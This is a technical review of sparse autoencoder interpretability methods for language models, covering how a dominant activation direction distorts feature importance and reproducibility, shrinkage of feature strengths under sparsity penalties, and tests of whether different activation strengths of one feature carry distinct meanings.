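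Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content", and two of their tests support the name. They trained linear classifiers for sentiment, topic and emotion on Qwen's activations. Average accuracy was 86.2 per cent on the full vectors, 86.3 per cent without PC1 and 38.7 per cent on PC1 alone, which is only a little better than guessing. They also replaced each token's coefficient along PC1 with the average coefficient at that position in the text. This raised the loss by at most 0.004 in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, whereas using the overall average raised it by 0.8 and 2.0. In Qwen, however, using the average for each position still raised the loss from 2.6 to 4.4. Qwen also has very long vectors after the first position, and if their positions differ between texts, averaging by position mixes them with shorter vectors.

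### Many exact ways to rebuild one direction

The other common score is a feature's *importance*. To measure it, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, set one feature's strength to zero and measure how much the loss rises. A dominant direction distorts this score too, because an SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways.

Suppose PC1 is the horizontal axis and the SAE has to reconstruct the vector (1, 0). It can use one unit feature pointing along the axis, with strength 1. It can also use two unit features at plus and minus 60 degrees, (0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866), each with strength 1, because their horizontal parts add up to 1 and their vertical parts cancel.

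Removing one of the two leaves an error of length 1, as large as the error from removing both. Three-quarters of the squared error lies off the axis, where the original vector had no component. On a massive activation of 1,500, the off-axis error would be about 1,300, far larger than the whole vector of an ordinary token. The feature therefore looks extremely important, although most of the damage comes from breaking a cancellation that the SAE introduced. The error is larger with steeper vectors. At 80 degrees, removing one leaves a squared error of 8.3 instead of 1.

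Activation space has many dimensions, so another SAE could use the pair (0.5, 0, 0.866) and (0.5, 0, −0.866), which rebuilds the direction just as exactly. The cosine between a vector from one pair and a vector from the other is 0.25. Two training runs can therefore rebuild the same direction equally well without learning any similar features.

TopK training does not directly favor the single vector, because it limits how many strengths are active but not how large they are. A penalty on their total size does favor it, because the pair's strengths sum to 2 and the aligned vector's strength is 1. In general, the strengths of unit vectors that rebuild x must sum to at least the norm of x, with equality only if every active vector points exactly along x. The proof covers a PC1 component on its own, but in a real activation vector, the features that rebuild PC1 may also represent content.

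Real dictionaries show such cancellation. For the 50 most important features, Delisle and Tan removed only each feature's contribution perpendicular to PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This produced 88 to 100 per cent of the usual rise in loss in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models. They also found that, for the features most aligned with PC1 in Qwen, the squared lengths of the perpendicular parts totalled 457 times the squared length of the parts' vector sum. For random sets of features, this ratio was about 1.

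### Which features recur across training runs

For most models, Delisle and Tan trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 47 per cent of all features recurred, but only 5.5 per cent of the 50 most important ones did. The figures were 48 and 6 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 62 and 4 per cent for Pythia-6.9B. Across the ten models, the top 50 features recurred less often where PC1 was more dominant (r = −0.93).

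The features responsible, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, are partly aligned with PC1, like the vectors at 60 degrees. Each dictionary has between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1 per cent of its active features, and at most 2.6 per cent of the tiles recur. Features with almost no alignment with PC1 recur at the normal rate. Five of the ten dictionaries also contain one or two features that point nearly along PC1, and these recur in every run.

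Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, seem to contradict this. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that features which recur in nearly every run carry most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction. Removing a random set of these features did much more damage than removing four times as many that almost never recur. But a random set contains few tiles if tiles are rare. It may also include several tiles that cancel each other, which do less damage when removed together than when removed separately. Delisle and Tan likewise find a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence over whole dictionaries (0.11 to 0.19). The reversal affects roughly the top 150 features, which matters because researchers often select features from the top of the list.

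### Penalising the size of the strengths

If the explanation is right, designs that penalise the strengths should give reproducible lists. Delisle and Tan compared five designs. BatchTopK limits the number of active features per batch of tokens, and JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold. A gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is, and penalises only the first. The classic design, ReLU with an ℓ₁ penalty, penalises the strengths. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 features that recur.

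| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU + ℓ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |

Only the classic design is reliable in every model. The gated results vary a lot and depend on tuning. In Pythia-6.9B, raising the gate penalty from 7 to 8 increased the figure from 15 to 77 per cent.

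Adding a size penalty to the TopK design is a more direct test, because only the penalty changes. In GPT-2, as the penalty rose from 0 to 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, the recurrence rate rose from 6.4 to 14.8, 52.1 and 94.9 per cent. The number of active features and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1 per cent.

The penalty raised the number of partly aligned features from 65 to 1,307 per dictionary, whereas the two-dimensional example would suggest that one aligned feature would replace the tiles. Partly aligned features still made up 73 per cent of the top 50, but 72 per cent of them now recurred, up from 3 per cent. The penalty seems to have made different runs converge on similar solutions, which still spread PC1 over many features.

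The penalty is also easy to get wrong. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with a different training procedure, the same penalty of 0.3 switched off nearly every feature. Even a well-chosen penalty shrinks the feature strengths, which is a problem for anyone interpreting them.

### Removing the component and restoring it

Delisle and Tan's own remedy avoids the penalty. They compute each token's coefficient along PC1, subtract that component and train the SAE on what remains. When they pass the reconstruction back to the language model, they add the original component and the mean. This preserves the signal that attention sinks depend on without requiring the SAE to reconstruct it.

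For an existing SAE, the investigator can save compute by leaving the dictionary unchanged and dropping from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes between 0.7 and 3.9 per cent of active features. The table again gives the percentage of features that recur. The figures for the top 50 differ slightly from those above because this ranking covers all active features, whereas the comparison of designs ranked only 1,500 per model.

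| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned features dropped | Top 50, trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Training without PC1 also improved the reconstruction. In Qwen, the error outside PC1 fell by 33.9 per cent, and the loss added by replacing activations with their reconstructions fell by 44 per cent, from 0.115 to 0.065. This is probably because the standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features on PC1 for tokens with massive activations. The new SAE has one extra number per token, the PC1 coefficient, but reducing its active features from 64 to 63 to compensate preserved 99.4 per cent of the gain in Qwen. In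 the other models, the error outside PC1 fell by only 0.8 to 4.9 per cent.

A reproducible list of features could still be useless, so Delisle and Tan also tried to control the model with it. To make the model switch between "is" and "are", they chose five features from each top 50 and copied their strengths from a sentence with a different subject. An attempt failed if copying from a sentence in which only another noun had changed also caused a switch. Dropping the aligned features from the lists raised the success rate from zero to 9 per cent in GPT-2, 32 per cent in Pythia-1.4B and 4 per cent in Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, it was about 65 per cent with either list.

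Published dictionaries vary in how much correction they need. For OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, which first rescale every activation vector to a standard size, the error outside PC1 is 1.03 times the total error. For Gemma Scope 2, the median ratio is 2.1. For Qwen Scope it is 98.8, but leaving out the 0.8 per cent of tokens with extreme norms lowers it to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers. Qwen Scope's training excluded such tokens, so the larger figure partly reflects inputs the dictionary was not meant to handle.

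### Where the correction matters less

The Gemma-2 models do not show the reversal under any of the five designs. Their most important features recur more often than average, and correcting for PC1 changes little. Their reconstruction scores still need the correction because the error outside PC1 is three to five times the reported error.

In some models, the first token causes most of the problem. Excluding it reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2. Ignoring the loss at the first position when ranking GPT-2's features raises the recurrence of the top 50 from 5.5 to 70 per cent without any retraining. Excluding the first token doesn't work for Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 still accounts for 99.7 per cent of the variance at later positions. It also fails for Llama if the text lacks the usual start-of-text token.

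The result also depends on how one removes a feature. Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's strength with another positive value the feature had taken elsewhere, instead of setting it to zero. In GPT-2, 83 per cent of the top 50 then recurred, even with the standard SAE. Only 27.5 per cent did in Pythia-1.4B, so zeroing can't fully explain the result in that model.

### A stable direction and an unstable list

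PC1 is a well-defined direction that stays much the same across SAE seeds. Each tile is also a direction, in the sense that it is a unit vector in the dictionary with a large measured effect, but the part of it that lies off PC1 may correspond to nothing in the network. A direction can therefore exist while a method's list of important features is an artefact of that direction's magnitude. If important features fail to recur, that is not evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, and a feature's large ablation effect in a single dictionary is not good evidence that the network uses its direction.

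Even after correcting for PC1, between a third and just over half of all features fail to recur in another run, and 11 to 28 per cent of the variance outside PC1 remains unexplained, depending on the model. Some of this remainder might be information that a sum of directions cannot express, but some of it comes from limits on how many features the dictionary has and how many can be active per token. In GPT-2, a standard SAE left 14.9 per cent unexplained. Doubling the number of features reduced this to 13.1 per cent, and allowing 128 active features per token instead of 64 reduced it to 11.3 per cent.

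## Checking whether a sparsity penalty has shrunk feature strengths

A sparsity penalty shrinks an SAE's feature strengths, which makes its reconstructions too short even when its directions are right and no dominant direction distorts its scores.

### How much the penalty removes

Suppose an activation vector contains one feature, with true strength g along a unit direction. If the SAE gives the feature strength f, the error has length g − f, and the classic training loss is

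(g − f)² + λf

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The slope of this loss with respect to f is −2(g − f) + λ, which is zero when

f = g − λ/2

If g is less than λ/2, this value is negative and the best permitted strength is zero. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every strength and deletes any strength smaller than that amount. With λ = 0.2, the amount is 0.1:

| True strength | Strength with penalty | Share lost | Multiplied by 1.11 |
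|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 33% | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 83% | 0.02 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Weak instances of a feature lose the largest share of their strength, so multiplying by a single factor can't correct every instance. A factor of 1.11 restores a strength of 1 but hardly helps the others. A factor of 1.5 restores a strength of 0.3 but raises the output for a strength of 1 from 0.9 to 1.35. Adding 0.1 to every nonzero output would correct the first three rows. The strength in the fourth row can't be recovered, because an output of zero could come from any strength up to 0.1.

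The error also makes graded features look more binary. A feature with strength 0.08 in most texts and 1 in a few would appear absent wherever its strength is 0.08.

The calculation changes when several active directions overlap. If two have cosine c, the penalty lowers each feature's strength by λ/(2(1 + c)), provided both stay active. With λ = 0.2, the reduction is about 0.06 each for the earlier "cat" and "happy" directions, which have cosine 0.6, and would be 0.25 each if the cosine were −0.6. The penalty can also raise a strength. Suppose a middle direction has cosine 0.6 with each of two others, which are perpendicular to each other. One unit of the middle direction can partly replace 0.6 units of each of the others, or 1.2 units in all, so moving strength to it lowers the penalty. With the same λ, the middle feature gains about 0.07 and the other two lose about 0.14 each.

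These formulas give the best strengths for each vector, but an SAE's encoder must estimate them with one linear map and a simple non-linear function. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse combination exactly if there are more directions than dimensions and two or more features can be active together. The encoder would therefore make some errors in strength even without the penalty.

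### From the lasso to feature suppression

Statisticians know this effect from the lasso, a form of linear regression that Tibshirani described in 1996. The lasso applies the same penalty to the regression coefficients, which selects a few variables and shrinks their coefficients. One remedy is to use the lasso only to select the variables, then refit their coefficients without the penalty.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, reported the same problem in SAEs. They trained one SAE on each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, with 2,048 directions for 512 dimensions, and divided the norm of each reconstruction by the norm of the original vector. To correct the problem, they tried a remedy much like the one for the lasso. They froze the encoder so that the same features stayed active, gave each feature a scaling factor, and trained the factors and the decoder without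 the penalty. The table also gives the language model's perplexity when it runs on the reconstructions.

| Layer | Norm ratio, original SAE | Norm ratio, after repair | Perplexity, original SAE | Perplexity, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 93.8 | 78.8 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 85.3 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 85.1 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
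| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 73.2 | 61.3 |

On average, the repair lowered the squared error by 9 per cent and the perplexity that the SAEs had added by 24 per cent. The scaling factors alone reduced these by 6 and 16 per cent. Training the encoder as well made many more features active, although an SAE is meant to use only a few at a time.

The pattern across features in layer 5 partly fits the derivation. Weaker features needed larger factors (r = −0.71 with the logarithm of strength), and the amount added to a feature was almost uncorrelated with its strength (r = −0.08). But features that were active more often also needed larger factors (r = 0.79), which the derivation does not predict. Scaling each feature by a single factor is the wrong form of correction, because it adds more to the feature's strong instances than to its weak ones. One reader asked why Wright and Sharkey had not added the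 missing constant back instead.

A norm ratio below 1 is not enough to establish shrinkage. If an SAE has only the second of the two directions needed to rebuild (3, 4), the best it can do is (0, 4). The norm ratio is 0.8, although the one strength it reports is exactly right. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use a measure that avoids this problem:

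γ = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of (x̂ · x)

Here x is the original vector and x̂ is its reconstruction. Dividing every reconstruction by γ reduces the squared error as much as rescaling can, so γ is 1 when the overall scale is right and below 1 when the reconstructions are too short. If x is (0, 4) and is reconstructed exactly, γ is 16/16 = 1. If a penalty shrinks the reconstruction to (0, 3.6), γ is 12.96/14.4 = 0.9. In a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 for SAEs of the classic design and fell further as the penalty increased.

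Long vectors dominate both averages, so massive activations can make shrinkage hard to detect with γ. Subtracting 0.1 from a strength of 1,500 barely changes γ, even if most features on ordinary tokens have lost a third of their strength. The investigator should therefore remove the dominant component before calculating γ.

### Refitting the strengths

Since γ is an average over the whole dictionary, it cannot identify which features have shrunk. A more detailed test repeats the lasso remedy for every activation vector:

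1. Run the encoder on vectors that were not in its training data, and record which features are active for each one.
2. Keep the dictionary fixed, and keep every inactive feature at zero.
3. Find the non-negative strengths of the active features that minimise the squared error, without any penalty.
4. Compare the new strengths with the encoder's, separately for weak and strong instances.

In the one-feature example, refitting raises the strengths of 0.9 and 0.2 to 1 and 0.3, and leaves the deleted instance at zero. If strengths rise on average, the encoder was probably underestimating them. A lower error is only weak evidence of this, because refitting cannot increase the error and usually reduces it.

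*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to SAEs of the classic design and to TopK SAEs, which have no penalty. Refitting improved both, but on average it raised the strengths only in the classic design. Refitting closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two designs, so shrunken strengths were not the only problem with the penalised SAEs.

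Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. Both SAEs had 128 directions and about four active features per input. On 5,000 new activation vectors, refitting had these effects:

| SAE | Reduction in squared error | Average change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Classic design, with penalty | 91.2% | +22.5% |
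| TopK, without penalty | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The rise in strength matters more than the better fit, because refitting cut the TopK error by nearly two-thirds even though the TopK strengths had no overall bias. Bal's percentages are probably not typical of language models. Four directions span half of an eight-dimensional space, so refitting has far more room to reduce the error than it does with 64 directions in a space of thousands of dimensions.

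A good fit after refitting also does not show that the directions are correct. Before refitting, the average errors were 0.0143 for the penalised SAE and 0.0106 for TopK. If the percentages above apply to these averages, refitting reduces them to about 0.0013 and 0.0037, so the penalised SAE would then fit better. But its dictionary contained a close match (a cosine of at least 0.9) for only 77 per cent of the 22 features that the toy model represents well, while the TopK dictionary contained one for all 22.

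Refitting can also raise strengths for reasons other than shrinkage. Suppose a vector contains two units of "happy" and one of "cat", whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but only "happy" is active in the SAE. Refitting gives "happy" a strength of 2.6, because the new strength includes the part of "cat" that lies along the "happy" direction. An investigator can check for this by running the same test on an SAE trained without a sparsity penalty and on artificial vectors with known strengths.

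The test can also miss a feature whose strength is too low. *Feature absorption* occurs when a general feature and a specific one often appear together and the SAE builds part of the general feature into the specific feature's direction. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that the general feature then sometimes fires weakly or not at all. Refitting may not raise its strength, since the specific feature's direction already supplies the missing part.

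Using refitted strengths instead of the original ones can change whether an intervention works on a particular sentence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, refitted the strengths of published SAEs for Gemma and Llama models. In one Llama experiment, they copied the strengths of 12 features from one sentence to another to make the model switch between "is" and "are". This worked for 175 of 304 inputs with the original strengths. When they used refitted strengths and rescaled the change to the same total norm, 11 of those 175 inputs no longer switched and one other input did. They do not assume that either set of strengths is correct.

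### Separating detection from estimation

In the classic design, one number determines both whether a feature is active and how strong it is, which can shrink strengths even without a sparsity penalty. Because directions overlap, the encoder often calculates a small positive value for an absent feature. If these false values reach 0.1, lowering the encoder's constant term by 0.1 removes them but also lowers every true strength by 0.1. Three newer designs avoid this problem.

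A **gated SAE** detects features and estimates their strengths separately, and penalises only detection. Both use the same encoder directions, but the strength estimate has its own scale and constant. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found γ close to 1 for this design. It also needed about half as many active features as the classic design for similar reconstruction quality. Each training step takes 50 per cent more computation because training the detection part requires an extra reconstruction term. Total training time usually increases by much less, since much of it is spent producing the language model's activations.

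TopK makes it easy to set the number of active features, but simple and complicated tokens all get the same number unless the limit applies to a whole batch, as in BatchTopK. Some features also stop firing altogether during training. Gao and colleagues saw this happen to as many as 90 per cent of features without countermeasures, and to 7 per cent in an SAE with 16 million features when they used two. Delisle and Tan found that the most important features can also vary more between training runs when there is no penalty on size.

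**JumpReLU** sets values below a feature's threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train SAEs that use it with a penalty on the number of active features instead of their strength. For one feature, keeping the full strength g then adds λ to the loss, while deleting it adds g². The SAE should therefore keep the feature if g exceeds √λ. With λ = 0.01, the cut-off is 0.1, as in the earlier example, but a strength of 0.3 stays at 0.3.

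A small change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active features unchanged, so that count gives no useful slope for adjusting the thresholds. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues therefore use an artificial slope for values close to the threshold, and the width of that range is an extra setting to choose. With the same number of active features, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations at least as well as TopK SAEs and better than gated SAEs. They had more features that fire on over 10 per cent of tokens than gated SAEs did. Such features tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 per cent of the dictionary.

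All three designs still output zero for weak instances of a feature. A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.1 gives zero for a true strength of 0.08, as the classic design does. The three designs remove the bias from the strengths they don't set to zero, but a zero doesn't show that a feature is absent.

Researchers used all of these designs in 2025 and 2026. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 (released in 2025), all of which are JumpReLU. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists JumpReLU for the same collection's transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, and TopK for some other transcoders. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trains BatchTopK SAEs, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the gated design.

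The classic penalty is still in use. *D-Scope* (2026) trains SAEs with it, alongside TopK and JumpReLU, on an image-generating model. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) modifies the penalty to fall less heavily on strong features, which limits shrinkage but does not eliminate it. An investigator therefore needs to check how a dictionary was trained before relying on its feature strengths.

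### Whether shrinkage counts against directions

Shrinkage is an error in estimating feature strength, which the graded account already includes. The derivation starts from an activation vector that is a direction multiplied by a strength, and shows that a smaller strength gives a lower training loss. If an SAE outputs 0.9 where the network stored 1, the direction can still be correct. The missing 0.1 is a flaw in the SAE, and explaining it doesn't require a new kind of representation.

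The refitting test supports this interpretation when it recovers the missing length, because the recovered part is a weighted sum of directions the SAE had already selected. Any remaining error may come from missing features, wrong directions or a code that no sum of directions can express, and the test does not show which.

The best reply is that this argument assumes features have a true strength independent of the SAE. Researchers often have no definition of a feature apart from what an SAE learns. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues use the word only in that sense, partly to avoid having to define features in the network itself. On that definition, an SAE with a larger penalty defines different features rather than measuring the same ones less accurately, and the penalty's bias becomes part of their definition. Whether a text contains "a little" of some feature then depends partly on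 λ.

The penalty can distort the directions too. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues froze the directions of a classic SAE and corrected only its strengths. This eliminated the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the gated design's improvement, which suggests that the penalty had also led the SAE to learn worse directions. Removing the penalty would not correct every error in the directions, however. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer directions than there are true features merges correlated features, and that the reconstruction term of the loss causes this.

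The reply is a good objection to treating SAE features as established facts about a network, but it does not make shrinkage evidence against directions. Two SAEs can give the same direction strengths of 0.9 and 0.7 for the same activation vector because their penalties differ, even though the network has not changed. In toy models, the experimenter knows the true strength and can measure the error directly. In a language model, refitting removes λ from the estimate of strength, but the estimate still depends on the dictionary and on which features are active. Testing whether the network itself uses different strengths of a feature is a separate task that requires interventions.

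## Testing what different strengths of one feature mean

Suppose a feature has strength 1 in one text and 5 in another, and the investigator has checked that a sparsity penalty did not cause the difference. The two strengths could be related in three ways:

- They could measure how much of one property is present. A sentiment feature might be stronger when a review is harsher.
- Only the difference between on and off could matter, so that 1 and 5 mean the same thing.
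- Different ranges could stand for different properties, such as sport below 2 and business above 4.

The graded reading of the direction-only account covers the first two cases. The third case conflicts with the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis because two unrelated features would share one direction.

### Three tests

Researchers often label a feature from the texts where it is strongest, but those texts don't show what weaker activations mean. The first test is therefore to sort the feature's activations by strength into ten equal groups (deciles) and explain examples from each group separately. The person or model writing the explanations should not be told which group the examples come from. Weak examples that don't fit the label should be interpreted carefully, because they may be errors that the encoder makes when directions overlap.

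The second test replaces each strength with one of two values and measures the change in the network's loss. The values can be zero and one if the decoder's vectors can adjust. Otherwise, the upper value should be the feature's average strength when it is on, since replacing a typical strength of 50 with 1 would nearly delete the feature.

The third test changes the feature only within one range, for example by setting strengths between 2 and 4 to zero. It needs a control that sets to zero the same number of values of similar size from another range.

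| Test | Strength grades one property | Only on or off matters | Ranges differ in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain each decile | Same property, more or less of it | Same property, no trend | Different properties |
| Replace with two values | Loss rises | Loss hardly changes | Loss rises |
| Delete one range | Same property suffers, more so at high strengths | Same property suffers equally | Only that range's property suffers |

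A rise in loss in the second test rules out a purely on-or-off code but can't distinguish the other two cases.

### Dictionaries with only zeros and ones

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature whose meaning looks clear only when it activates strongly. The feature belongs to a transcoder for SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters. In its top seven activation deciles, it fires inside the documentation strings of Python code. In the lower deciles, it also fires in many contexts unrelated to code.

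Quirke and colleagues suspected that the exact strengths in dictionaries carry uninterpretable information, so they trained dictionaries whose features are only on or off. They took the TopK design, which keeps k strengths per token, and added a step that replaces each positive strength with 1. As with JumpReLU's thresholds, training requires an artificial slope, so they used that of a smooth S-shaped curve.

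To score a feature, the researchers showed a language model 40 texts from across the feature's activation deciles and asked for an explanation. The model then used the explanation to distinguish 50 texts in which the feature fires from 50 random texts in which it does not. In a second version, it judged whether the feature fires on a highlighted token. An explanation that fits only the strong instances scores badly on both tests.

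On the highlighted-token test, the binary transcoders for SmolLM2-135M matched or beat ordinary ones in every layer and at every k. But when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature's score by how often it fires, the binary transcoders often did worse, because a small number of their features fired very often and tended to have low scores. In layer 9, one binary feature fired on over half of all tokens, while no feature of the ordinary transcoder fired on more than a tenth.

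A few such features can reverse the comparison. Suppose 99 features score 0.9 and each fires on 0.1 per cent of tokens, while one scores 0.5 and fires on 50 per cent. The plain average is 0.90, and the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.57.

A single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B did not show the reversal. The binary transcoder stayed ahead after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 for highlighted tokens and 0.70 against 0.67 for whole texts. This run also used a different optimiser from most of the runs on smaller models, so model size may not be the reason.

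Quirke and colleagues suggest that training moved the information from the low deciles into the frequent features. They suspect that some mixing of meanings is unavoidable, but say they cannot prove it. A different training method may avoid the frequent features. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) penalise both the entropy of the features' firing rates over a batch of inputs and correlations between features. They report that their binary dictionary has no such frequent features and has more interpretable features than the alternatives they tried. Because on/off values sometimes lose information, they also offer a version that recovers it by combining several binary features into one number.

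High scores also need checking. One binary feature labeled "search" had perfect scores, yet it failed to fire on several occurrences of "search" and similar words. The random texts in the test rarely contained such words, so these misses did not lower its scores.

A binary dictionary only indirectly tests whether the network uses strength, because the dictionary can learn to represent a graded strength with several features. For example, three features with the same output vector could switch on at strengths of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and together reproduce strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Even so, inserting the binary transcoders into the language model raised its loss more than inserting ordinary ones with the same k. The model therefore uses some information that this number of on-or-off features can't represent.

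Recognising a concept may need less information than predicting text. Quirke and colleagues trained small classifiers on a few features at a time. The binary transcoders did better in three of the four layers, by 2 to 7 percentage points, but did 5 points worse in the first layer.

### Binarising the network's own activations

The second test is more direct when it changes the network's own activations instead of a dictionary's. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues ran it on small transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron has few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the loss at a fixed level. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer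 reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream.

They then gave each remaining node a low value ℓ and a high value r. An activation below (ℓ + r)/2 becomes ℓ, and any other activation becomes r. With ℓ = 0 and r = 4, an activation of 1 becomes 0 and an activation of 3 becomes 4. They introduced this step function gradually during training, starting from a function that leaves activations unchanged.

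The circuits for many tasks still worked after binarisation, but others did not, and the results were noisy. Larger models were generally easier to binarise when the number of nonzero weights was fixed. When total size was fixed, models with more nonzero weights were easier to binarise, even though sparser models have smaller circuits. A circuit with fewer parts may therefore store more information in the strength of each part.

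One node that seems impossible to binarise takes three distinct values: one outside a list, one inside a list and one inside a list within a list. It belongs to a circuit that decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. The circuit works in three steps:

1. An attention channel detects opening brackets.
2. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far and writes the average to one coordinate of the residual stream. A higher average indicates deeper nesting.
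3. A later attention head compares the average with a threshold, set by an attention sink, and signals a double closing bracket only if the average is high enough.

This explanation can be tested. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. If the list grows to 20 tokens without further opening brackets, the average falls to 0.1 and the model should treat the list as flat. Gao and colleagues found that long nested lists do cause this error, and that ordinary transformers of similar ability make it too. They could also make the model treat a flat list as nested by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

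This node has three values, too many for a binary code, but they still grade one property. More nesting gives a higher strength, which fits the graded account. The strength also depends on the length of the text, so an investigator who compared only short lists would think it measured nesting more precisely than it does. Other nodes are graded too. Gao and colleagues mention some, especially in attention keys, whose strength rises steadily through a text so that recent tokens receive more attention.

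### Concepts in ranges of a single neuron

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue for the third possibility, that one neuron represents several concepts in different ranges of its activation. They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of a layer's hidden state, usually in the second-to-last layer, so it is one axis of activation space. The concepts are mostly class labels, such as the four topics of the AG-News collection.

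For each neuron and concept, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on texts labelled with that concept. The concept's range extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, which covers about 99 per cent of a normal distribution. The activations for a single concept closely followed a normal distribution.

To erase a concept, they selected the neurons with the largest average absolute activation on it (30 per cent of all neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 50 per cent in GPT-2). They then set each selected neuron to zero, either always or only when its activation fell within the concept's range. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

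| Model and dataset | Target concept, always | Target concept, range only | Other concepts, always | Other concepts, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

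Limiting the deletion to a range erased the target almost as well as always setting the neurons to zero, and it did less damage to the other concepts. Llama's perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 7.0 to about 8, compared with 12 or 13 when the neurons were always zero. But in Llama the other concepts still lost between 48 and 66 points, so the method was far from selective.

Overlap between the ranges is a likely reason. In Haider and colleagues' measurements for Llama, the distributions of two concepts overlapped by more than half in 48 per cent of comparisons on DBPedia, 56 per cent on AG-News and 76 per cent on Emotions, even though they describe the overlap between concepts as minimal. BERT had much less overlap, below a quarter in most comparisons on all three datasets.

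Ranges this wide separate two concepts only if their mean activations are very far apart. Suppose two concepts have the same standard deviation and their means are two standard deviations apart. Their distributions overlap by only about 32 per cent, but the first concept's range contains 69 per cent of the second concept's activations. The means would have to be about five standard deviations apart for the range to contain less than 1 per cent of them.

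The comparison also lacks the control that the third test requires. Deleting a neuron's activation only some of the time would probably do less damage than always deleting it, even if the ranges had no special meaning. A fairer comparison would delete the same number of activations from a different range of the same neurons.

Haider and colleagues also compared texts from different parts of the same activation range. In one neuron's "science and technology" range, texts near the mean were about chips and processors, those near the upper end mentioned business, and those near the lower end mentioned sport or world affairs. But the language model that identified these themes was given the class labels and each text's position in the range, which could have biased the themes towards the expected pattern.

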